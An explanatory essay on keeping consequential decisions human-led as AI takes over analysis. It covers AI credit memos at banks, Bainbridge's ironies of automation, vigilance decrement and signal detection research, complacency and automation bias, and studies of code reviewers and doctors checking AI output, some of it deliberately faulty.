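# Which consequential decisions to keep human-led as AI automates analysis

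## From doing the analysis to supervising it

When a machine takes over a task, the person who used to do it often stays on to monitor the machine and intervene when needed. Engineers and psychologists call this supervisory control and have studied it since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in power stations, chemical plants and cockpits. AI is now bringing the same arrangement into offices, where software does a growing share of the analysis behind decisions. Governing bodies (groups with formal authority to decide for an organisation or a public, such as boards, regulators, courts and policy committees) therefore have to settle which decisions a person must still think through and which a person may simply approve.

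Commercial lending illustrates this change. Traditionally, a company asks for a loan, analysts collect its accounts and write a credit memorandum on its finances and the case for lending, and a credit committee decides. In its 2026 announcement of a collaboration with OpenAI, the Pennsylvania lender Customers Bank gave AI much of the work around that decision: collecting documents, preparing credit memoranda and legal documents, and monitoring the collateral after closing. By October, a pilot had closed select loans in seven days instead of the usual 30 to 60, according to PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026). The figure comes from the bank, covers only some of its loans, and measures speed rather than loan quality, which will take years to assess.

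The bankers are still working. On an earnings call that spring, the bank's chief executive described training staff to be "builders and managers" of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the voice on the call was the chief executive's AI clone. Managing agents means telling them which documents count, reading what they produce, catching errors such as a memo that treats a one-off property sale as regular income, completing files an agent could not finish, and signing off on the result. A text from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) divides a supervisor's work in much the same way, into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience.

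The engineer Thomas Sheridan defined supervisory control with machinery in mind. In the strict definition that the article *Supervisory control* takes from him, the computer acts on the process and adjusts to the results, while the operator programs it from time to time and continually receives information. An agent that writes memos does less, since it produces a document and then waits. Lessons from the control room therefore apply to the credit committee by analogy, and some apply better than others.

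Consequential decisions, such as whether to make a business loan, have large or hard-to-reverse effects on people, safety, money or rights. They can be human-led or human-approved, and the official record may not show which. In a human-led decision, a person forms the judgement and answers for it, with machine analysis as one input. In a human-approved decision, a machine recommends and a person accepts or rejects. A loan committee member leads the decision if they study the accounts and form a view of the borrower before looking at what the AI's memo adds. If they only open the memo, find nothing odd and vote yes, they are approving the AI's recommendation.

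Bankers' descriptions of their practice often fit both human-led and human-approved decisions. Lugo (2026), in *Banks are using AI to review loans*, interviewed advisers about how banks decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. They said AI refreshes credit scores and updates property values, while a loan officer or credit committee signs off on the reserve. One of them, Gabe Nachand, said this is because regulators and auditors want to know which factors produced the number and why it differs from loan to loan. That demand favours human-led decisions, because it is hard to defend a figure one does not understand, but it does not guarantee them, since AI can draft the defence as well. Knowing that a person makes the final call does little to show that a decision is human-led, because a person also makes the final call when approving an AI's decision.

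### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of why the work automation leaves to people is difficult, is mostly about industrial plants. It describes a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that were not chosen for how well people do them. The two most important are monitoring the automatic system and taking over, or calling someone more experienced, when it goes wrong.

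Taking over from an automated system requires skill. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots the target, corrects too far, and overshoots the other way. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring automatic controls may now perform like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

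Bainbridge saw two problems with the knowledge operators need to diagnose a fault. People retrieve this knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they acquire it only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom instruction is a poor substitute. The first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would never have developed those skills. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants manually would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has been idle until an alarm sounds has no time to do this.

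Monitoring is harder than it looks. People cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens, so the plant needs automatic alarms, and then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. The company also bought the computer because it makes these decisions better than the operator does, weighing more factors and working faster. The operator therefore cannot check each step in real time, and can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear what standard the operator can use to accept or reject the computer's. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". A partial solution is to make the computer decide by methods, and at a pace, that a person can follow, even where that makes it less efficient.

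The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a human to step in, may require the most spending on training, because the people supervising them no longer get any practice from ordinary work.

Bainbridge based this argument on scattered studies and plant experience, and ran no experiment to test it as a whole. The part about speed applies least to a credit committee. Bainbridge granted that people without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers", and a committee can usually postpone its decision. It could even redo the AI's analysis from the original accounts, which a plant operator with seconds to spare cannot do, though that would use up the time the AI saved. The parts about knowledge still apply, because a banker who has never built a cash-flow forecast will struggle to find the mistake in one even with plenty of time.

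Four decades later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, applied the argument to their own discipline. Human factors engineers, they write, treat variability in human performance as a defect to be removed through training or design, even though systems keep running only because people improvise when the plan doesn't fit the situation. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no new training, and the pilots did not know about the software that pushed the nose down in two fatal accidents. Like Bainbridge, they argue from cases. Bainbridge had already found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Still, a governing body that writes its reviewers a checklist should take this argument into account, because reviewers who can only follow the list will be of little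 help with an error that is not on it.

### Which part of the job the machine has taken

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over, called the stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. These terms are more exact than a statement like "the bank uses AI", which could mean any or all of them.

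When a bakery asks a bank for $2 million to build a second factory, the bank's work has four stages. It first acquires information by collecting the bakery's accounts, tax returns and property records, and requesting any that are missing. It then analyzes them to produce, for example, a cash-flow forecast, a risk score or a memo. Next it selects an action, such as lending the full amount, refusing, or lending $1.5 million against the building. If it decides to lend, it carries out the decision by issuing the contract and releasing the money. A machine can do any of these stages without doing the others, and can do more or less of each. When selecting an action, for instance, it might list the options, recommend one, or go ahead unless somebody objects before a deadline. The degree of automation is higher when the machine handles later stages or does more within a stage. Researchers have studied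 how the degree of automation affects people's ability to cope when the machine fails.

The human-approved decision begins at selection, because that is where a recommendation appears. In practice, the line between analysis and selection is blurry. If a memo gives the bakery a risk score of 81 out of 100, everyone in the room understands which decision that implies, even though the memo doesn't state a recommendation.

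AI in banking is now well into the second stage. The first AI agent at the Canadian-American bank TD is a first-stage tool that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, according to Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that elsewhere AI tools score business borrowers and draft the loan memos before bankers meet to discuss them, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. At First Internet Bank of Indiana, agents have cut the compliance review of a government-backed small-business loan from eight to ten hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). The chief executive wants staff to use the freed time to do twice as much business, so any human checking of each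 file presumably has to fit within the remaining hour.

Banks are not unusual in this. *SkillCenter* (2026), a paper on AI agents, contrasts assistants whose suggestions a person reviews one by one with newer agents that take a broad request, such as analysing a genetic dataset, and return finished work that "the human reviews selectively". The paper describes how these tools work but does not count their users. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite a Pew survey from late 2025 in which 21% of US workers said AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% a year earlier. They expect the human role to move towards specification, verification and oversight, but concede that labour-market data barely show this so far.

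AI tools have advanced faster than job descriptions have changed. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The tasks were chiefly in software and research engineering, and METR counted a task length as within reach if the AI succeeded half the time. Work at the limit of that reach is as likely as not to be wrong, so supervising it takes substantial work.

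The four stages are safest used to state who does what, because they may not predict how people behave. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models may fail to describe operators in complex real systems.

### Scoring a supervisor

Whatever the stage, the supervisor has to tell faulty output from sound output, and psychologists have a standard way to score that. In signal detection theory, a reviewer who flags a faulty memo scores a hit, and one who flags a sound memo raises a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty memos that the reviewer flags; the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones. Neither means much alone, since a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate. Two formulas combine them:

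d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve below which that proportion of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0; z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer tells errors from correct cases, regardless of how readily they raise an alarm. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reviewer requires before raising an alarm. It is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when they are eager to.

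Here are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 50% | 2.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Confused | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

The reluctant reviewer misses half the faulty memos, while the confused one misses fewer than a third. Yet the reluctant reviewer is as good as the alert one at telling faulty memos from sound ones. More training would not help someone who already sees the problem but does not think it worth raising. That person needs a reason to speak up, or a smaller penalty for being wrong. The confused reviewer needs better information, more time or more skill, and encouraging them to object more often would mostly produce more false alarms.

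When errors are rare, people become more reluctant to flag memos. If 10 memos in 1,000 are faulty, the alert reviewer catches about 8 of them and wrongly holds up about 158 sound loans, while the reluctant reviewer catches 5 and holds up 23. Few credit departments would tolerate the alert reviewer for long. The formulas assume bell curves of equal spread for faulty and sound cases, which may not hold. With only 10 faulty memos, one lucky catch also moves the hit rate by ten percentage points.

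Supervision can fail in four main ways:

- Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch increases.
- Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right.
- A supervisor who has lost situation awareness no longer knows the current state of the process, what it means and what is likely to happen next, and is out of the loop because the machine has been doing the work.
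- Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over, though field measurements of it for AI are still few and disputed.

These failures have different causes, so fixing one can leave the others in place, even though they look alike from outside because a person was present each time and the error still went through. An alarm helps a tired operator notice a problem but does not restore the skill needed to respond. Simulator practice maintains that skill but does not keep the operator informed about the current state of the real process. Plants used to make operators write down instrument readings to prevent complacency, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

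Remedies can also conflict. Bainbridge put the limit of effective monitoring at about half an hour. A plant that rotated its operators every half hour to keep them alert would replace each one at about the time they had developed a feel for the process.

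## Why people watching for rare errors miss more of them over time

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force. His experiments were the first systematic laboratory work on this decline, now called the vigilance decrement, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies.

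### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth simulated radar watching with a pointer on a blank white dial. The pointer moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two. The observer sat alone and pressed a key on seeing a double jump. Double jumps came 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, according to *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev). Over a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. *Perception and Communication* (Broadbent, 1957) reports that the air force then checked its own records of submarine detections and found a similarly rapid drop.

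Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Two people who alternated every half hour performed at a roughly constant level. So did observers who heard "Yes, that's right" or "You missed one there" over a loudspeaker after each signal. A telephone call an hour into the watch, asking the observer to do even better, restored full performance for about another half hour. Telling observers to be especially alert while a marker crossed a danger zone on a second display had no effect.

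Telling observers in advance to be attentive clearly failed, and that is the kind of instruction an organisation is most likely to write into its procedures. People often conclude from these results that urging observers to be attentive does not work, which may be too broad. The phone call was both an appeal and an interruption, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Some later experiments found that the decline depends on how long a signal lasts. Fraser asked people to spot an oversized circle among ordinary ones. Detection declined when each circle stayed on the screen for one second, but not when it stayed for more than two. Broadbent had people watch twenty dials for a dangerous reading that remained until they responded, and they were as quick at the end of the session as at the beginning. But Adams ran an experiment similar to Fraser's and found no significant effect of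 duration on the decline. Observers still got worse in a version of the clock test that kept them busy by having them press a second key for every ordinary jump.

### What declines

Suppose a reviewer of loan memos starts the day by catching 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. By noon the reviewer catches only 65%. That figure alone cannot show what has gone wrong, a point Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make about vigilance research in general. The false alarms are needed too. Here are three invented versions of the same reviewer at noon:

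| Reviewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the day | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Noon, stricter criterion | 65% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Noon, lower sensitivity | 65% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Noon, not looking for just under a fifth of the time | 65% | 8% | 1.8 |

The reviewer with the stricter criterion (c has risen from 0.2 to 0.7) needs encouragement to object, such as a reminder of how many faults to expect. The reviewer who has lost sensitivity needs rest, a slower pace or a clearer presentation. The reviewer who keeps looking away needs help refocusing, such as an interruption or a shorter session, but their scores look like a mild case of both other problems.

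Psychologists have argued over these possibilities since 1961, when Broadbent suggested that observers were becoming stricter about what they counted as a signal, not less sensitive. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the dispute. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, but J. F. Mackworth and Taylor, whose observers watched for a brief pause in a moving clock hand, found a loss of sensitivity. The same year, Jerison and Pickett proposed that observers were deciding whether to look at the display at all.

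By the late 1970s Parasuraman had partly reconciled the conflicting results. In his analysis, sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone, rather than with one present at the same time. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many that should have shown no loss under Parasuraman's rule.

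In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that many of these losses were artefacts, because observers in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms that the number has little room to fall. If a session contains 50 sound items, an observer with a false-alarm rate of 1% will probably raise none, and so will one whose rate has dropped to 0.2%. With hits falling and false alarms staying at zero, the researcher calculates a loss of sensitivity even if the observer has only become stricter. To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals and included some creatures without four legs, which drew more false alarms. When they compared only the targets with these near misses, they found a shift in criterion but no change in sensitivity. Fraulini and colleagues (2017) objected to the argument in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings*,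 and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it leaves out much of the earlier literature.

A newer method varies the strength of the signal and plots how often people respond at each strength. Loss of sensitivity flattens the curve, a stricter criterion shifts it sideways, and lapses of attention lower its top, because someone who is not looking misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani used this method with 99 young adults in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) and found all three changes. But in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley, Gyles and colleagues tested 356 people with a noisy display and a forced pace of 40 trials a minute, conditions they chose to encourage a loss of sensitivity. They found decisive evidence for stricter criteria and more lapses, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalysed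 data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

Klein and Feltmate, writing before that result, thought it was unjustified to rule out sensitivity loss across all vigilance tasks, and one task cannot settle the question. Still, the best recent evidence suggests that a tired reviewer who misses an error is more likely to have been reluctant to object, or not really looking, than unable to see it.

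### Why it declines

One explanation is that a monotonous watch lowers arousal, the body's readiness to respond. Stimulants reduce the decline in detection, and lack of sleep makes it worse. Klein and Feltmate cite an experiment in which caffeine reduced a similar decline in jumping spiders. However, Broadbent described a study by Wilkinson in which people watched for a flash of light that could appear only right after a buzzer. The buzzer gave them extra stimulation every four seconds, yet their performance fell more over the session than it did with a steady background noise. Low arousal also does not easily explain why people in a dull room keep noticing a signal that stays in view.

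Resource-depletion theories, by contrast, treat watching as hard work that uses up a limited mental supply, which only rest can restore. Some evidence supports them, since harder tasks often produce steeper declines and people say they feel stressed and tired afterwards. But Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, observe that the "resources" usually remain abstract, and that researchers have yet to show that the brain's fuel reserves play a causal role in the decline.

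The depletion theory also predicts that feedback should not stop the decline, since it gives people no rest, though it might make them try harder and so do better throughout. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, had 595 students watch characters flash up for 40 milliseconds and press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause between blocks of 90 trials, when half saw their accuracy score and the rest saw only a countdown. Without feedback, d′ fell by 0.17 per block, or about 0.7 from the first block to the fifth. With feedback, it fell by only 0.03 per block.

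That is hard to reconcile with depletion, although the whole task took nine minutes and so provides little evidence about the fourth hour of a shift. Thomson and colleagues criticised short tasks of this kind, so the drop in d′ may not be purely a loss of sensitivity. However, hit rates also declined less with feedback.

The result fits better with theories in which mental capacity stays the same but people gradually use it for something else. In the opportunity-cost version, they weigh the value of watching against the value of thinking about other things, though not necessarily consciously. People report more stray thoughts as a task goes on. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to two new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the rise in distraction and the fall in performance. The evidence is weaker for another version, in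 which people's control over their attention declines with time. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that found no such decline and another that found only a small correlation between that decline and the vigilance decrement.

Expectations probably also contribute. Observers tend to overestimate at first how often signals will come, and they report fewer as they learn the true rate. This would explain the stricter criterion, and Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports it. But expectations cannot explain the whole decline, since Broadbent noted that people's performance declines again when they return to the same task a few days later, by which time they should know how rare the signals are.

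Klein and Feltmate expect that several of these mechanisms usually operate at once, and Lupiáñez and colleagues largely agree. For job design, the important disagreement is over whether breaks are the only remedy, as they would be if depletion were the main cause. The feedback results suggest that organisations have other options.

### From the clock to the control room

Some researchers doubt that this decline in vigilance matters much outside the laboratory. Hancock argues that experimenters create it by making people monitor something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that drivers of automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and that people doing military surveillance show similar declines.

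Air traffic control offers weaker evidence than one might expect. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reviews 34 studies of how to measure or predict controllers' vigilance. Most took place in simulators, usually with 10 to 30 participants, and four used data from real or realistic shifts. None produced a predictive model that its designers had validated on live operations. Simulator sessions lack the fear of a career-ending mistake, the unpredictability of real traffic and the fatigue that builds up over several days and nights of shifts. Aich and colleagues write that failures of attention appear consistently in incident records, but acknowledge that logs cannot show where a controller's attention was just before a near miss.

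Besides watching, controllers talk to pilots, follow many aircraft and coordinate with neighbouring sectors. Experiments with complex tasks give mixed results. Jerison found that monitoring three displays instead of one made the decline much worse. Adams and colleagues used 6 to 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although their observers missed plenty of signals throughout. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) combined a detection task with simulated driving for 12 minutes and found that the decline depended on the measure used and how fast the targets came. A controller's performance over a shift is therefore hard to predict from the clock test.

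Much of the argument about plant control rooms is extrapolated from laboratory results. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, a study of operators in industries such as power and rail, begins from experiments in which fainter signals or a second task made people slower and less accurate. But an abnormal reading in a plant often stays on the display until someone deals with it, as in Broadbent's twenty dials. That should make a steep decline in detection less likely, provided the operator looks at the right display in time.

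The largest body of evidence from real work comes from breast screening. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women. Screening found cancer in 0.82% of the women, making it about as rare as Mackworth's signal. Yet the share of cancers the experts detected did not fall as they read up to 200 women's images without a break of 20 minutes or more. *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), an earlier study of seven readers at one English centre, found that they recalled more women for further tests in the first 10 cases after a break than in the next 10. Given the steady detection rate in the larger study, this drop looks more like a fall in unnecessary recalls than a growing reluctance to raise an alarm.

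Unlike Mackworth's observers, mammogram readers set their own pace and can look at each image until they decide. They are also experts who know that someone could die if they miss a cancer. The data cannot show which of these differences protects them, and they could also have rested when they felt their attention slipping.

### Is reading an AI report a vigilance task?

Hemmerich and colleagues reserve "vigilance" for monitoring that demands little until something rare happens, like driving on an empty motorway. They call more continuous and demanding work, like driving through a city at rush hour, "sustained attention". By that definition, someone who studies an AI's credit memo and checks it against the borrower's accounts is not doing a vigilance task, even if faulty memos are rare. The text stays in front of the reader, who can reread it. The mammogram results are a better guide to this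 work than the clock test, and they give little reason to expect performance to collapse after half an hour.

Mammogram reading is an imperfect guide to reviewing memos. A mammogram reader forms a judgement from the original image, while a memo reader receives a finished analysis. The memo may also be fluent but wrong, with no visible sign of the error.

Other ways of supervising AI look much more like Mackworth's task. A person might watch an agent's actions scroll past, or approve a long queue of short recommendations against an hourly target. Network security analysts already do a version of this job when they watch a console of machine-generated alerts. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* treats their declining attention as a limit on how much protection the software can provide, and cites laboratory tasks in which performance began to fall within 15 minutes, or as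 few as 8 when the task was especially demanding. Requiring a click on every item probably would not turn such a job into active reading, because the observers who pressed a key for every jump of the pointer still got worse over time.

Performance can be steady but poor. The observers in Adams's experiments missed many signals even though their performance hardly declined. A reviewer who knows that nearly all the memos are sound could start the day needing strong evidence before flagging an error and keep that standard until evening, missing errors throughout.

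### Changing the job

Researchers have studied breaks longer than any other remedy. Mackworth's half-hour rest fully restored performance, and in another early experiment a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Ten-second pauses alone were not enough in Robison and colleagues' study, where students who received no feedback got worse despite them. These findings don't establish how often people should take breaks during a working day. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of how to schedule controllers' shifts, finds the evidence on how long people can work without a break apparently contradictory, perhaps because jobs differ so much. Frequent rotation in a plant also has the drawback Bainbridge identified, that each new operator needs time to get a feel for the process, whereas a loan reviewer can stop between files and lose very little.

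Feedback has helped in many experiments, though Robison and colleagues found several in which it did not. People trained with feedback also tend to do better after it is removed. In one study, soldiers who had practised detecting improvised explosives with feedback outperformed those who had practised without it, although both groups' performance still declined during the test. False feedback has sometimes helped too, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from feeling that someone is tracking your performance. Similarly, Fraser's observers performed much better when he stayed in the room.

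Giving reviewers feedback on real AI reports is difficult because nobody knows at the time which ones are wrong. An organisation would have to plant reports containing known errors, tell reviewers soon afterwards whether they had caught them, and make sure no planted report reached an actual decision.

Planting errors would also help by making errors less rare. In experiments, people detect a larger share of signals when signals are more frequent, and those who train with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become scarce. Some of the improvement comes from a greater willingness to object. When Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets between 2% and 36%, hits and false alarms both rose with it. A department that plants errors should allow time for more mistaken objections, and measure both hits and false alarms to learn whether its reviewers have become better at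 telling good reports from bad or just more willing to object.

Changing the material and its pace may be cheaper. People detect signals more reliably when the signals are clear and stay visible, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people perform better when they control the pace of a task. If Parasuraman's distinction applies to documents, software should show each figure in a memo next to the matching figure in the borrower's accounts, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember one while looking for the other. His experiments used tones and lights, so this needs a trial with documents. A quota of files per hour would work against these changes by taking away reviewers' control over their pace, which mammogram readers have but clock watchers did not.

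## Why reviewers check less when a system is usually right

A rested, attentive reviewer can still let an error through because they trust the system that made it. Suppose an AI drafts credit memos, and for months every memo the reviewer checks is sound. The reviewer gradually stops opening the borrower's accounts. Unlike the decline in attention with time on watch, this complacency comes from what the reviewer has learned about the system, so there is little reason to expect a break to cure it.

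Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). A loan reviewer makes the first error by approving a loan because the memo counts income the borrower does not have, and the second by overlooking the bankruptcy of the borrower's main customer because the AI left it off a list of risks. Complacency can lead to both, since a reviewer who had opened the accounts might have caught either mistake. But people also make these errors after checking. A reviewer may see that the income looks wrong and assume the AI has information they don't.

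### Watching the gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss faults. Participants in a flight simulation simultaneously kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold a steady level, and supervised an automatic system that monitored four gauges. When the system detected a fault, it turned on a red light and fixed the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the stray pointer and press a key.

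An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the system caught 14 faults in every block, for others it caught 9 in every block, and for the rest it alternated between the two. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also that the system was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

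In the first ten minutes the groups did not differ significantly. After the fourth block, people with the alternating system were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with the constant system stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, and the constant group improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

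A system that caught 9 faults out of 16 produced about as much complacency as one that caught 14. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a real difference, but it suggests that steady performance can make people complacent even when the system is not very good. The researchers thought this happened because people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and do not revise it unless something forces them to.

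When the gauges were the only task, participants caught faults very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. So the faults were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they were busy with other tasks.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, builds on this result. They argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete for attention, people give less of it to the one a machine seems to be handling. Automated advice can have a similar effect, because people who already have an answer may stop looking for evidence against it. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency. Automation bias persisted despite training and instructions, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. A governing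 body should therefore not expect much from a second signature or a line in the manual telling reviewers to stay critical.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), however, cites research in which automation bias appeared even in people with no competing tasks, and grew as the advice became harder to verify. A cash-flow forecast may take an afternoon to check, while a gauge takes only a glance. Making the review of AI memos someone's only job may therefore not be enough to keep them checking.

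### Four hundred code reviewers

Software projects keep unusually good records of how people review AI work over months. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a shared program by opening a "pull request", which a reviewer can approve, send back for changes or just comment on. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. These reviewers wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers divided the reviews into ten groups according to how many the reviewer had already done.

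| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews approving the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews requesting changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments per review fell by 22%. Within each person's own reviews, the rise was smaller, from 30.1% in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. About half the reviewers approved more often, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change. Even the last group approved less than half the time.

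In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of AI pull requests and 37.8% of human ones in the same projects. By June, they approved about 39% of AI pull requests but only 29.1% of human ones, so they had not become more lenient towards human-written code. These figures pool reviewers each month, so they do not show whether individual reviewers changed their minds.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents deserved more trust. They may have faced a growing backlog and approved when in doubt. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and much of that time was probably spent waiting. Or they may have approved out of habit, looking less closely after many good experiences. The researchers favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their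 comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only become more trusting for good reason would have approved more while inspecting just as carefully.

That argument is weak, because the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as how hard the reviewer looks. If the agents' code got better, a careful reviewer would approve more and comment less. All four agents that the researchers analysed individually received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. The pull requests did not get shorter, but a change of the same length can contain fewer bugs. Better AI code would also explain why approvals rose for AI code but not for human code.

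The researchers found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against the explanation that the agents generally improved. But reviewers gain experience over time, and with a median of 17 reviews each, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

To tell justified trust from carelessness, researchers need to know which work is faulty, and the simplest way is to plant the faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a defect in the other two. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functionality.

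Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the next three, after seeing their earlier results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their certainty that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who knew the programming language well did better than others, but frequent users of AI agents did not. Nobody wrote the code without the agent, so the experiment did not measure how many defects people would have caught or created by themselves.

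### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medical experiments often include that missing comparison, or at least compare wrong advice with right advice. One of the largest effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) appraises in *Augmentation or erosion?*. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

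Those were errors of commission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of errors of omission, in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Both experiments included far more AI errors than readers would see in a clinic, so they show that experts can make both kinds of error, but not how often patients would be harmed.

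*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and inserted serious errors into three of the six for the other half.

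Blinded assessors scored the reasoning of doctors given good advice at 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose advice included errors. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors did harm only in the three altered cases, the gap there was about twice as large. Part of the gap exists because the second group lacked good advice in those cases, and we cannot tell from the trial how doctors would have done without AI. We also cannot conclude that the course was useless, since every participant had taken it.

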